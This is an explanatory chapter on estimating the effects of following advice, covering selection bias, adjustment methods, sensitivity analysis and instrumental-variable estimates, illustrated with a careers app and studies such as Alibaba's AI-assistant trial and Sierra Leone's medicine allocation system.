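Overriding can also hide an adviser's mistakes when only followed advice is scored. If an adviser gives good recommendations in 60 cases out of 100, and the manager rejects half of the 40 bad ones and follows the rest, then 60 of the 80 followed recommendations are good. The adviser scores 75% instead of 60% because of the manager's judgement.

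Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied how managers overrode a hiring algorithm at 15 firms that hire for low-skilled service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire, and the algorithm rated them green, yellow or red by how well they were likely to do. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. The main measure of success was how long workers stayed, since the median worker left after 99 days and firms spent weeks of that time on paid training. Workers hired after a firm introduced the test stayed about 25% longer, so the ratings evidently contained useful information.

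The researchers counted an exception whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one did. To allow for differences between groups of applicants, they divided the number of exceptions by the largest number the manager could have made. This rate averaged 22%.

Hoffman and colleagues found that when a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, the workers that manager hired stayed for 6% to 7% less time. If managers chose yellow applicants over green ones only when they had good reason, such as something they learned in an interview that the test did not measure, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. The researchers concluded that managers often overrule the test because of bias or error, though some exceptions may still reflect real knowledge.

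They compared managers, rather than individual decisions, partly because of the problem in the day-shift and night-shift example. In a month when the green applicants are weak, a manager may be right to hire a yellow one, even if that person soon leaves. Averaging over many months reduces the effect of such cases. But because exception rates weren't assigned at random, the managers who seldom overrule the test may also be better recruiters in other ways.

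A second comparison partly addresses this by looking within the same group of applicants. Green applicants who were passed over but hired later stayed about 4% longer than the yellow applicants hired ahead of them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The evidence was clearer when managers had hired red applicants first: the greens and yellows they passed over, once hired, stayed about 14% and 12% longer than those reds. This comparison is still limited because it includes only the passed-over applicants whom someone later thought worth hiring.

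The firms' data also did not record job offers. If every green applicant turned the job down, hiring a yellow one would look like an exception even though the manager had followed the test. This is less likely in groups with at least as many green applicants as jobs, and the results held when the researchers looked only at those groups. They also checked whether managers were accepting shorter stays to get faster workers. They found no sign of this among the quarter of workers whose hourly output they could measure.

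The pension experiment gives another reason to doubt that people override advice mainly because they know better. About 27% of participants believed their original portfolio had a higher expected return and a lower risk than the recommended one, but only 3% had such a portfolio. Those who were mistaken moved about 14% of the way to the recommended portfolio, compared with 26% for everyone else. The researchers asked about these beliefs after the final choice, though, so some participants may have been justifying a decision they had already made.

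### Earning reward through selection

Selection can distort an adviser's training as well as analysts' comparisons if the training rewards the adviser for matches among its followers. Even the coin-tossing version of the careers app could then earn a high score. Suppose half of its 1,000 users plan to go into care work and half into bookkeeping. Whatever the app says, 90% of each group will carry out their plan and the rest will end up in the other field. Users enrol only if the coin lands on the field they had already planned to enter.

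About 500 people enrol, and 450 of them (90%) match. Of the 500 who do not enrol, 50 match. The match rate across all users is 50%, and the courses have not changed anyone's career. The app neither predicts nor influences careers, so the extra 40 points among its followers come entirely from their prior agreement with its advice.

The app's score could rise further if it lost followers, as happened with the off-putting version in the earlier example. Suppose a long application form deterred all but the 250 most determined followers, 98% of whom reach their planned field. The match rate among followers would rise from 90% to 98%, even though everyone would end up in the same job as before.

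The wording of a message could have the same effect as a long form. One that describes a course as "ideal if you already have experience of caring for someone" will appeal to people who were likely to become care workers anyway. In *Mitigating Targeting Bias in Content Recommendation with Causal Bandits*, Zhao, Goodman and colleagues describe a related problem on Amazon's shopping site. Some content there is written for particular groups of customers, who may be more or less likely than others to act on any recommendation. This self-selection can bias systems that learn from past behaviour how to rank content.

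If the reward depends on the number of matches among followers rather than the match rate, the safest strategy is to recommend whatever is most popular. Suppose that 700 of the 1,000 users plan on care work. Coin-toss recommendations would agree with 500 people's plans and produce 450 matches among followers, while recommending care work to everyone would agree with 700 and produce 630.

An app that can identify what each user already plans to do, perhaps because the user has just said so, can score better by recommending that plan. The recommendation would count as foresight but be of little use to the user. This also creates an incentive to neglect undecided users, who are harder to predict and may have more to gain from good advice.

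Scoring the app on everyone who receives a recommendation would stop the long form from improving the score, since 500 of the 1,000 users match with or without it. Telling people to do what they were going to do anyway would still improve the score. To correct for this, the designers need to know what happens when people receive no recommendation.

Vlontzos, O'Riordan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Incremental Recommendation via Causal Models* that a system trained to maximise the chance of a stream after a recommendation will favour devoted fans, who are easy to predict and would often find a new album themselves. Spotify has tried to correct for this in its music and podcast recommendations. It already withheld recommendations in a small random share of cases, and the researchers used these cases to train a model that also predicts whether someone will play the content without a recommendation.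 The new policy recommends something only if the person is likely to play it after seeing the recommendation and unlikely to play it otherwise.

In a randomised test on millions of users, Spotify showed 7.1% fewer recommendations under the new policy than under the same model without the second condition. Time spent on recommended content fell by 0.37%, with an interval from a fall of 0.86% to a rise of 0.21%, so the dropped recommendations had added little or nothing to listening. Vlontzos and colleagues also infer that about 93% of the original recommendations led people to content they would not otherwise have found. The test does not support that figure, because the researchers chose the cut-off for dropping recommendations, and a stricter one might have removed many more without reducing listening.

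## Why adjusting for known differences is not enough

Analysts who cannot run an experiment usually try to remove selection bias by comparing followers with non-followers who resemble them. Suppose the careers app had asked new users which jobs they had recently applied for, before recommending anything. Some had already applied for jobs in the field that the app went on to recommend. The 1,000 users might then divide like this:

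| Past applications in the recommended field | Followers | Followers' match rate | Non-followers | Non-followers' match rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 280 | 90% | 80 | 80% |
| No | 120 | 40% | 520 | 30% |

The totals are the same as before, but the gap within each row is 10 points, the true effect of following the advice, instead of 38.3.

*Matching* pairs each follower with one or more non-followers who have the same traits, and uses their outcomes to estimate what would have happened had the follower ignored the advice. Here it assigns a rate of 80% to 280 followers and 30% to the other 120, for an average of 65%, the figure missing from the app's records. *Regression adjustment* estimates the same figure by fitting a formula that predicts non-followers' outcomes from their traits, then applying it to the followers.

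With many traits, exact matching becomes impractical because few people share the same age, schooling, region and work history. The *propensity score* combines all the traits into one number, the estimated probability that someone with those traits follows the advice. In the example, it is 78% (280/360) for users with past applications and 19% (120/640) for the rest. Analysts can match people on this score, compare them within narrow bands of it, or give more weight to non-followers whose scores are typical of followers. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used 70 bands to compare 1,984 people who had chosen to use AI companions with 18,276 people in three comparison groups.

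### What the methods assume

All these methods assume that, among people who are alike on the measured traits, whether someone follows the advice is effectively random, which statisticians call *unconfoundedness*. They also need some non-followers who resemble each follower, since otherwise there is nobody to compare that follower with.

The assumption would hold if, among users with the same history of applications, enrolment depended only on whether the sign-up page happened to crash when they tried it. It would fail for a woman whose aunt manages a care home and has already promised her a job. She never needed to apply anywhere, so she is in the "No" row. She enrols because she knows the course will be useful, and a year later she is counted as a match, though she would have been one anyway.

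If enough followers had private knowledge like hers, the table could look the same even if the course did nothing. The followers' rates would have been 90% and 40% without it. No one could tell from the table alone whether the course had an effect.

*Mind the Gap* (Zhou, 2023), a paper on algorithmic advice, relies on this assumption to separate how people respond to a recommendation from the effect of the recommended treatment itself. The assumption would fail if, for example, a doctor overrode the algorithm because a patient looked sicker than the chart indicated.

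### Checking adjustment against experiments

Researchers can test adjustment when an experiment has measured the true effect in the same population. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2022) does this for four Twitter features: personalised push notifications, personalised emails, the algorithmic timeline and a filter for low-quality notifications. In each experiment, a randomly chosen control group never had the feature. Everyone else had it by default but could switch it off, and 1% to 10% did.

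The researchers used the control group to calculate the true effect on people who kept the feature. They then set that group aside and compared people who kept the feature with people who switched it off, as an analyst without an experiment would have to. They tried matching on three traits. They also tried regression and propensity-score weighting on twelve traits, including account age, number of followers and several privacy settings.

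For both kinds of notification and the timeline, every method gave the wrong direction for the effect. Personalisation increased the time people spent on Twitter, but the adjusted comparisons suggested a decrease. For the filter, which cut the number of strangers that users blocked, the methods gave the right direction but overstated the effect by a factor of 2.5 to 5.

The usual check for balance did not reveal the problem. After weighting, the two groups' averages differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations on almost every measured trait, which analysts generally accept as good balance. Milli and colleagues suggest that the people who opted out may have been heavy users, or may have known that they would enjoy Twitter more without personalisation. They describe a "Catch-22" in which platforms offer people choices partly because nobody can model what each person wants, but adjustment works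 only with such a model.

Twelve traits is not many, however, and people could opt out at any time, so there was no natural start date from which to measure their earlier activity. Facebook's data are much richer. *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018) examined 15 advertising experiments from 2015, with 500 million user observations. Seeing the advertisement corresponds to following advice, but it depended on how often people visited Facebook and whom its software targeted. The experiments therefore test adjustment in general, not adjustment for people's decisions about advice.

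The researchers measured *lift*, the percentage by which an advertisement raised purchases among the people who saw it. The table gives four of their results. The adjusted figures come from comparing people whose propensity scores fell in the same band.

| Experiment | True lift | Raw comparison | After adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 11 | 8.6% | 392% | 7.1% |
| Study 4 | 73% | 316% | 99% |
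| Study 15 | 2.4% | 126% | −13% |
| Study 9 | 2.4% | 4,074% | 1,724% |

Adjustment worked very well in Study 11 and fairly well in Study 4, though some other methods were more accurate in Study 4. In Study 15 it removed most of the bias but still made a slightly helpful advertisement look harmful. Even the best method put the lift in Study 9 at 1,306%. In half of the studies that measured purchases, the estimates were consistently wrong by more than a factor of three. The researchers achieved good balance on the measured traits in every study, so balance did not distinguish the successes from the failures.

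More data and newer methods helped only somewhat. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) analysed 663 Facebook experiments with over 5,000 facts about each user. The better method it tested, double machine learning, combines a model of who sees the advertisement with a model of who responds. This method beat the raw comparison in about four out of five cases. But for late-stage outcomes such as purchases, its median estimate of lift was 24%, while the true median was 5%. The researchers attribute the error more to the data than to the models, because Facebook did not keep the details of the auctions that decided who saw which advertisement.

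### Where adjustment does better

Despite these failures, adjustment tends to help when the data record the reasons for people's choices. In Study 4, adding a composite score that Facebook had built from its own data cut the estimated lift from 143% to 99%. The reanalysis of the Coronary Drug Project also removed most of the gap between participants who took their placebo faithfully and those who didn't by accounting for changes in their health.

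Young and Dillon (2026), in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release*, studied a Windows feature that Microsoft switched on at random for some users while others chose it for themselves. For one measure of general performance, adjusting for users' past behaviour and device specifications recovered the experimental result. This took careful work, including removing users who were almost certain not to adopt the feature. With badly tuned machine-learning models, the adjusted estimate was as biased as the unadjusted one.

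The same data and methods overestimated the feature's effect on the outcome it was meant to change. The adjusted comparison showed a 54% reduction, but the true reduction was 43%. Among people who had adopted the feature, the measured traits predicted this outcome barely better than guessing, which was a clue that adjusting for them might not be enough.

Young and Dillon also reanalysed the job-training data that the economist Robert LaLonde used in 1986 to test such methods. In the experiment, training raised earnings by about $1,800. Four methods gave estimates between about $1,100 and $2,400 when the comparison workers came from one national survey. When they came from another survey, three of the methods gave about $1,000, but matching on propensity scores gave an estimated loss of about $1,300.

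Comparing how each person's behaviour changes over time removes the effect of fixed differences between people. Suppose followers of the careers app sent 10 job applications a month before the course and 14 afterwards, while non-followers went from 4 to 6. Followers sent 8 more than non-followers afterwards, but they were already sending 6 more, so the estimated effect is 2. This *difference-in-differences* method assumes that without the course the followers' applications would also have risen by 2. That assumption would be wrong if people tended to consult the app just after hearing that they were about to lose their jobs.

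### How strong would a hidden difference have to be?

Analysts can also calculate how strong a hidden difference would need to be to overturn their result. Suppose a promised job, which the app does not record, raises a user's chance of a match by 40 points whether or not the user enrols. If such promises were 25 points more common among followers than among non-followers with the same history of applications, the bias would be 0.25 × 40 = 10 points, which would account for the course's entire apparent effect. If a promise raised the chance by 20 points, promises would have to be 50 points more common among followers to produce the same bias.

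The *robustness value*, which Cinelli and Hazlett introduced in 2020, expresses this as a single number. *Omitted variable bias sensitivity analysis with clustered treatment assignment* (2026) defines it as the minimum strength that a hidden trait, equally associated with treatment and outcome, would need to reduce the estimate to zero. Strength here means the share of the remaining variation that the trait explains. If R² is the share of the variation in matches that following explains once past applications are taken into account, then

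f² = R² / (1 − R²)

robustness value = ½ (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

For the careers app, R² is 0.90%, so f² is 0.0091 and the robustness value is 9.1%. A hidden trait that explained 9.1% of the remaining variation in both following and matching could therefore reduce the estimated effect to zero.

*Sensitivity Analysis for Causal ML* (2025) describes how to judge whether 9.1% is a lot by using measured traits as benchmarks. In the example, past applications explain 33% of the variation in following, and 18% of the variation in matches that following leaves unexplained. A hidden trait with about half as much influence on matching, and less than a third as much on following, could be enough. A promised job might well have that much influence, so a cautious analyst would not rely on the 10-point estimate, even though it happens to be correct.

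The same calculation works for repeated observations. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) applies it to an estimated negative effect of the minimum wage and gets a threshold of 4.38%. Hidden differences weaker than that could not have made the effect statistically insignificant.

An estimate can have a high robustness value and still be inaccurate. In the Microsoft study, the estimate for general performance was right, but a hidden trait explaining only 1.31% of the remaining variation could have reduced it to zero. The estimate for the targeted outcome was wrong by 11 points, yet the true effect was so large that a hidden trait would have had to explain 74.8% of the remaining variation to reduce the estimate to zero. Young and Dillon therefore recommend also testing against values other than zero, such as the size of effect that would justify the treatment's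 cost.

### Comparing the followers of two advisers

Randomly assigning people to advisers does not make it fair to compare the advisers' followers. Suppose the careers company gives 1,000 randomly chosen users a blunt version of its app and another 1,000 a friendly version with the same recommendations. Assume this time that the courses have no effect on anyone's career. Each group contains 200 keen users, 400 waverers and 400 uninterested users, of whom 80%, 50% and 30% respectively will end up in the recommended field. Only the keen users follow the blunt app, while both the keen users and the waverers follow the friendly one.

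| | Blunt app | Friendly app |
|---|---|---|
| Number of followers | 200 | 600 |
| Match rate among followers | 80% | 60% |
| Match rate among non-followers | 40% | 30% |
| Match rate among all users | 48% | 48% |

The two apps had identical results, but the blunt app looks better among both followers and non-followers. The friendly app turned the waverers into followers. The waverers did worse than the other followers but better than the remaining non-followers, so moving them lowered both groups' averages.

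The app people receive affects whether they follow its advice, so analysts cannot treat following advice as a prior trait like age or schooling. *Causal Inference* (2017) traces this warning to Cochran (1957) and Rosenbaum (1984), who showed that adjusting in this way for something the treatment may have affected generally biases the estimate.

The problem arises whenever researchers drop inactive users after random assignment. *Challenges and Solutions for Bandits in the Wild* (2026) reports a trial of a system that recommends quiz questions. Of the 713 people who registered, the analysis of correct answers covered only the 211 who had answered at least 30 questions. Similar shares of the two groups reached 30 questions (30.6% and 28.6%), which is mildly reassuring. But the people who remained could still differ between the groups, if one version kept the strongest players and the other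 kept the most patient. The paper acknowledges that the comparison no longer covers everyone who registered.

In 2002 the statisticians Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a solution called *principal stratification*, which groups people by how they would respond to each assignment, not just the one they received. With two apps there are four possible groups: people who would follow either app, only the friendly one, only the blunt one, or neither. The app a person receives does not change their group, so random assignment balances the groups across the apps, and comparisons within each group are fair. Among the keen users, who would follow either app, the match rate is 80% with both.

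Some questions make sense only within such a group. If the company wanted to know which app led to better course grades, it could compare the apps only among people who would enrol with either one, because nobody else would have a grade in both cases. *A First Course in Causal Inference* discusses the medical version, in which some patients die before doctors can measure the outcome. The treatment's effect on that outcome is well defined only for patients who would survive with or without the treatment.

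However, nobody can see which group each person is in. If the analyst assumes that no one would follow only the blunt app, the group sizes are easy to work out. The 20% who follow the blunt app would follow either, the 40% who ignore the friendly app would follow neither, and the remaining 40% are waverers. But the friendly app's 600 followers are a mixture of keen users and waverers, and estimating the two groups' outcomes separately takes further assumptions. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* objects that, for some effects of this kind, no real experiment could disprove the assumptions. It also questions how useful it is to know the effect on an unidentified group that may be very small.

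The always-followers, compliers and never-followers in the original example are also principal strata, defined by whether each user would enrol with a reminder and whether they would enrol without one.

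## How random encouragement recovers an effect of following

The reminder lottery lets an analyst estimate how much the course helps compliers as a group, even though nobody can tell which of the careers app's 1,000 users they are. The 500 users who got a reminder should resemble the 500 who did not, even in things the app never recorded, such as whether they had already been promised a job. The analyst can therefore compare those two groups instead of followers and non-followers. If reminders affect match rates only by getting people to enrol, any systematic difference in match rates between the groups must come from the users who enrolled because of a reminder.

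### Letting chance influence a choice

In an *encouragement design*, researchers randomly choose some people to receive a prompt, offer or message that makes an action more likely, but leave everyone free to decide. The design is useful when compelling people would be unethical or would require very large incentives. Imbens's 2014 review, *Instrumental Variables*, cites papers by the statistician Marvin Zelen from 1979 and 1990 as forerunners. EGAP's guide for experimenters, *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, gives the example of a letter encouraging flu vaccination, sent to randomly chosen doctors. The letter made vaccination more likely but didn't determine who got it, so researchers could use it to study whether vaccination kept patients out of hospital.

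Economists had reached a similar idea by studying people who mostly choose their own treatments. From the 1920s, they looked for outside events that influenced those choices. A variable that does this is called an *instrument*. Imbens illustrates it with a study of how buyers at New York's Fulton fish market respond to the price of whiting. Comparing sales on expensive and cheap days would not isolate this response, because the price may be high when many buyers turn up. Storms at sea also raise the price by reducing the catch, but they presumably don't change how much fish people want at any given price. Dividing the storms' effect on the quantity sold by their effect on the price (both in logarithms) therefore shows how buyers respond to price alone.

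The careers app's reminder is an instrument in the same sense, with the advantage that a lottery decides who gets it. *Identification and Estimation of Local Average Treatment Effects* (Imbens and Angrist, 1994) and *Identification of Causal Effects Using Instrumental Variables* (Angrist, Imbens and Rubin, 1996) showed what this kind of division estimates when a treatment helps some people more than others. Under certain assumptions, it gives the average effect on the people whose choice the instrument changed, which the papers call the *local average treatment effect*, or LATE.

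### Four ways to respond to a reminder

Let Z = 1 for a user who gets the reminder and Z = 0 for a user who does not. Each user has two potential choices, just as each has two potential outcomes. F(1) is whether the user would follow the advice with a reminder, and F(0) is whether the same user would follow it without one. These choices can combine in four ways.

| Type | Without a reminder, F(0) | With a reminder, F(1) |
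|---|---|---|
| Always-follower | follows (1) | follows (1) |
| Complier | does not follow (0) | follows (1) |
| Never-follower | does not follow (0) | does not follow (0) |
| Defier | follows (1) | does not follow (0) |

Researchers usually say "always-taker" and "never-taker" because the treatment is often a drug or a programme that people take up. The careers app has no *defiers*, but it is easy to imagine one who had meant to enrol, found the reminder pushy and closed the account.

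### What the method assumes

Let Y(z, f) be a user's outcome with reminder status z and following status f. We include z for now so that we can state the assumption that the reminder does not directly affect the outcome.

*Random assignment* means that whether a user gets the reminder is unrelated to the user's potential choices and outcomes. In symbols, where ⊥ means "is independent of",

Z ⊥ {F(0), F(1), Y(0,0), Y(0,1), Y(1,0), Y(1,1)}

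A properly run lottery guarantees this. It would fail if, for example, the app sent reminders to whoever had logged in most recently.

The reminder must also change how many people follow. The *first stage* is the difference it makes, and it cannot be zero:

E[F | Z = 1] − E[F | Z = 0] ≠ 0

This is the easiest assumption to check, since the app records who enrolled.

The *exclusion restriction* requires the reminder to affect a user's outcome only by changing whether the user follows:

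Y(0, f) = Y(1, f) for f = 0 and f = 1

If this holds, we can go back to writing Y(0) and Y(1). Imbens and Angrist point out that random assignment does not guarantee it. The app can assign reminders by lottery, but it cannot control what else a reminder does to the people who read it.

*Monotonicity* means that there are no defiers, so F(1) ≥ F(0) for every user. Imbens and Angrist give an example where this would probably fail even with an otherwise sound instrument. Two officials screen applicants for a social programme, and one admits more people than the other. Even if applicants are assigned to officials at random, monotonicity requires the lenient official to admit everyone the strict one would have admitted, which is unlikely if the officials weigh several criteria differently. Most researchers argue that defiers are implausible in their setting, but Kowalski, in *Counting Defiers*,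 allows for them and develops ways to estimate how many there are.

Finally, one person's reminder must not affect anyone else's choice or outcome. For user i among n users,

F_i(z_1, …, z_n) = F_i(z_i)

and the user's outcome likewise depends only on that user's own reminder and own choice. This *no-interference* assumption is doubtful for a careers app. If a town has few vacancies for bookkeepers, a user who enrols after a reminder may get a job that would otherwise have gone to a user without one. The difference between the two groups would then grow even though the number of bookkeepers stayed the same. Imbens mentions an experiment by Crépon and colleagues that varied the scale of a job-training programme across labour markets, and found that the scale substantially changed the programme's average effect.

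### Why always-followers and never-followers cancel

Here are the two halves of the lottery, as someone who knew every user's type would see them.

| Kind of user | Reminded | Matches among them | Not reminded | Matches among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-followers | 100 | 90 | 100 | 90 |
| Compliers | 200 | 120 | 200 | 100 |
| Never-followers | 200 | 60 | 200 | 60 |
| All users | 500 | 270 (54%) | 500 | 250 (50%) |

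Always-followers enrol whether or not they are encouraged, and never-followers don't enrol in either case, so each group has the same match rate in both halves. Only the compliers differ, because all of them enrol in the encouraged half and none in the other.

To write this in general, let π_A, π_C and π_N be the shares of always-followers, compliers and never-followers. Random assignment makes these shares the same in both groups, apart from chance. The average outcomes are

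E[Y | Z = 1] = π_A · E[Y(1) | always] + π_C · E[Y(1) | complier] + π_N · E[Y(0) | never]

E[Y | Z = 0] = π_A · E[Y(1) | always] + π_C · E[Y(0) | complier] + π_N · E[Y(0) | never]

The terms for always-followers and never-followers are identical in the two lines, thanks to the exclusion restriction. Subtracting the second line from the first removes them and leaves the *intention-to-treat effect*, the difference in average outcomes between everyone encouraged and everyone not encouraged:

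E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = π_C · E[Y(1) − Y(0) | complier]

This is the average effect on compliers multiplied by their share of the users. To recover the effect itself, we need that share, and the first stage supplies it. With a reminder, always-followers and compliers follow. Without one, only always-followers do. So

E[F | Z = 1] − E[F | Z = 0] = (π_A + π_C) − π_A = π_C

Dividing one difference by the other gives

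LATE = (E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[F | Z = 1] − E[F | Z = 0]) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | complier]

In the careers app's records, the match rate is 54% among reminded users and 50% among the rest, an intention-to-treat effect of 4 points. The share who enrolled is 60% (300 of 500) with a reminder and 20% (100 of 500) without, a first stage of 40 points. The LATE is therefore 4/40 = 0.10, or 10 points. Following does raise a complier's match rate by 10 points, from 50% to 60%, which is much less than the raw gap of 38.3 points between followers and non-followers. The analyst can estimate this effect without knowing who the compliers are or measuring ambition, promised jobs or anything else that distinguishes followers from non-followers.

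If there are defiers, the intention-to-treat effect is the compliers' share times their average effect, minus the defiers' share times their average effect. Suppose that 40% of users are compliers who gain 10 points from following, and 10% are defiers who would gain 40 points. The reminder's overall effect is then 0.4 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 0, even though the course helps everyone in both groups. Angrist and colleagues emphasise that, without the assumptions, the ratio is only one intention-to-treat effect divided by another and may not be the average effect for any group of users.

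Researchers often calculate the same ratio by *two-stage least squares*. They first use the instrument to predict following, then relate outcomes to the prediction instead of to what people did. In the example, the predicted chance of following is 60% for users who were reminded and 20% for everyone else. The match rate rises by 4 points as the predicted chance rises by 40, so the slope is 0.10. This method gives the same answer as the division here, but it also lets researchers include other variables, such as a person's earlier behaviour.

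### When few people respond to the encouragement

Comparing everyone reminded with everyone not reminded removes selection bias but reduces precision, because most people in the comparison did not change their behaviour. With 500 users in each group, the 95% interval for the 4-point intention-to-treat effect runs from −2.2 to 10.2 points. EGAP's rule of thumb is that the LATE's standard error is roughly the intention-to-treat effect's standard error divided by the share of compliers. That share is 0.4 here, so the LATE's interval runs from −5.5 to 25.5 points, and the careers company could not rule out that its course has no effect. The raw gap has a much narrower interval, from 32.6 to 44.1 points, but it excludes the true effect of 10. The company would need about 4,900 users to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect with reminders.

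If a weaker reminder got only 4% of users to enrol instead of 40%, with the same 10-point benefit to each of them, the intention-to-treat effect would be 0.4 points. Detecting it would take about a hundred times as many users, close to half a million. In a trial with only 1,000 users, the first stage would be 4 points with a standard error of about 2.6, so its estimate could by chance be close to zero or even negative. The ratio could then be enormous or have the wrong sign.

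Such a study is harder to plan than an ordinary trial because researchers must predict the share of compliers as well as the size of the effect. EGAP recommends a method by Kirk Bansak that gives a worst-case sample size. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a quarter of a standard deviation, a study needs at most 907 people if 80% are compliers, and at most 1,688 if 60% are.

A small first stage also magnifies bias, and adding more users does not fix this. Suppose the reminder also prompted people to look at job adverts, and this raised the match rate by 1 point whether or not they enrolled. With a first stage of 40 points, the estimated LATE would be (4 + 1)/40, or 12.5 points instead of 10. With a first stage of 4 points, it would be (0.4 + 1)/4, or 35 points instead of 10.

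### Customer-service agents at Alibaba

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, used random access to an AI assistant as the encouragement. They ran the trial with Alibaba, the Chinese company that owns the shopping site Taobao. It included 5,940 customer service agents who handled refunds, exchanges and similar problems by text chat, all with less than a year in the job. For four weeks in January and February 2024, a randomly chosen 2,895 of them had an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of each customer's problem and a solution. They could send a suggestion with one click, edit it or ignore it. The other 3,045 worked without the assistant.

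The researchers measured following as the share of an agent's daily chats in which the agent sent a suggestion, edited or not. The average was 28.7%. About 18% of the agents with access never used a suggestion, and about 6% used one in every chat.

Agents used the assistant more if they were newer to the job, had received lower customer ratings, took longer per chat or handled fewer chats at once. The fifth of agents with the lowest earlier ratings used it in 39.3% of their chats, compared with 18.3% for the fifth with the highest.

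These figures show roughly how misleading a raw comparison could have been. Suppose the assistant had no effect, every agent kept the same average rating as before the trial, and each fifth handled the same number of rated chats. Chats with a suggestion would then have averaged about 3.01 out of 5 and the others about 3.26. The assistant would have appeared to lower ratings by a quarter of a point because weaker agents relied on it more.

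Ni and colleagues instead compared how the two randomised groups changed from the four weeks before the trial to the four weeks of the trial.

| Outcome | Effect of having access | Estimated effect of going from no use to use in every chat |
|---|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 7.9% shorter | 27.6% shorter |
| Length of chat | 1.1% shorter | 4.1% shorter |
| Share of ratings that were 1 or 2 out of 5 | 1.2 points lower | 5.4 points lower |
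| Average rating | 0.042 higher | 0.184 higher |
| Customers returning with the same problem within three days | no detectable change | no detectable change |

The middle column gives intention-to-treat effects and the right-hand column gives LATEs. In the ratings data, access raised use by 22.8 percentage points, so the LATE is 0.042/0.228 = 0.184. (For the two measures of time, researchers did the division in logarithms, so the percentages in the table do not divide exactly.) The LATEs are larger than the intention-to-treat effects but no more certain. For ratings, the 95% interval is about 0.01 to 0.08 for the effect of access and 0.03 to 0.34 for the effect of use.

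Customers were happier but no less likely to come back with the same problem. The researchers suggest this is because the assistant helped agents communicate but gave them no new powers to settle a complaint.

Several of the assumptions are easy to defend here. A lottery decided who had access, and agents without access could not use the assistant, so there were no always-followers or defiers. *Framework for Instrumental Variables* notes that with a yes-or-no treatment, the ratio would then be the average effect on everyone who was treated. Most agents worked from home and independently, which makes interference less likely.

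But agents varied in how much they used the assistant. *Two stage least squares estimation of average causal effects* extends the theory to treatments that vary in amount, for which the estimate averages the effects of different increases in use. EGAP warns that a single LATE doesn't properly describe such cases. Since access raised average use by only about a quarter, the right-hand column is best read as a rate of improvement per unit of use, not as a forecast of what would happen if Alibaba made every agent use the assistant in every chat.

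To check the exclusion restriction, Ni and colleagues looked at agents who had access but never used a suggestion. If access affects performance only through use, these agents should not have changed relative to the control group, and none of their changes was statistically significant. This is reassuring for the time taken to identify a problem, where the estimate was close to zero and in the opposite direction to the overall effect. It is much less reassuring for ratings, where the estimated change among these agents was 0.039, almost as large as the 0.042 for everyone with access. The interval is wide (−0.02 to 0.10), so the 0.039 could reflect chance, and because these agents selected themselves, it could also reflect a difference in trend. But if access did directly raise everyone's ratings by 0.039, almost none of the overall effect could be attributed to use.

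The researchers also estimated effects separately for agents with different earlier ratings. Access appeared to raise ratings by 0.81 points in the lowest fifth and to lower them by 0.28 in the highest. Part of this pattern may be *regression to the mean*, the tendency of unusually bad or good results to be followed by more ordinary ones, rather than the assistant helping weak agents and hindering strong ones. Agents with access in the lowest fifth went from 2.18 to 2.98, a rise of 0.80, while those in the highest fell from 4.01 to 3.85. Comparing each fifth with control agents in the same fifth would remove this problem, but the researchers describe their regression model as adjusting for fixed differences between agents and for changes common to all agents on each day, not for separate trends in each fifth.

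Some other evidence suggests that the assistant disrupted the best agents' work. When they used it, they spent an estimated 27% longer away from a chat while attending to others, though this estimate is imprecise, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes. These measures were not used to sort agents into fifths, so regression to the mean is a less obvious explanation for the changes.

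### Medicine deliveries in Sierra Leone

In Alibaba's trial, most agents with access ignored most suggestions. *Improving Access to Essential Medicines via Decision-Aware Machine Learning* (Chung, Bayoh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system whose recommendations people nearly always followed. Sierra Leone provides free medicines to pregnant women and young children but delivers them to health facilities only once a quarter, so some facilities run out while others have too much. The system forecasts how much of each product a facility will need and recommends how to divide the available stock. In the second quarter of 2023, the government introduced it in 5 randomly chosen districts out of 16. District staff could override its recommendations.

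The researchers measured how closely districts followed the recommendations by comparing the quantities they allocated with the recommended ones. On a scale where 1 is complete agreement, the five districts scored between 0.89 and 1. These scores include cases where staff would have chosen the same quantity without the system, so they partly reflect prior agreement.

The outcome was how much medicine patients received, measured in standard deviations. The data covered 1,058 facilities over five quarters, and the regressions controlled for fixed differences between facilities and for changes over time.

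| Estimate | Result | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression of medicine received on following | 0.075 | 0.023 |
| First stage: effect of random assignment on following | 0.887 | 0.016 |
| Instrumental estimate of the effect of following | 0.115 | 0.038 |

The first stage is so large that dividing by it raised the estimate by only 13%, from an implied intention-to-treat effect of 0.102 (0.115 × 0.887) to 0.115. Dividing by Alibaba's first stage multiplied its estimates by about four.

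The instrumental estimate is about 50% larger than the ordinary one because the two use different variation in following. The ordinary regression uses all of it. Some of that variation arose because the government randomly gave the system to some districts and not others, and the rest arose because staff, circumstances or recording errors made some allocations closer to the recommendations than others. The instrumental estimate uses only the random part. Since the ordinary estimate is lower, closer following among the places that had the system must have come with smaller gains than the random comparison suggests.

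One explanation is that staff overrode the system where they knew demand was about to rise. Those facilities would have done well despite following less closely, which would make following look less useful than it was. Errors in measuring agreement could also pull the ordinary estimate towards zero. Chung and colleagues attribute lower agreement in two districts to problems with logistics and communication, but these problems probably don't explain the difference, because if they also delayed medicines, they would make close following look more useful than it was. The difference could also be due to chance, since it is only 0.04 and its standard error is roughly 0.03.

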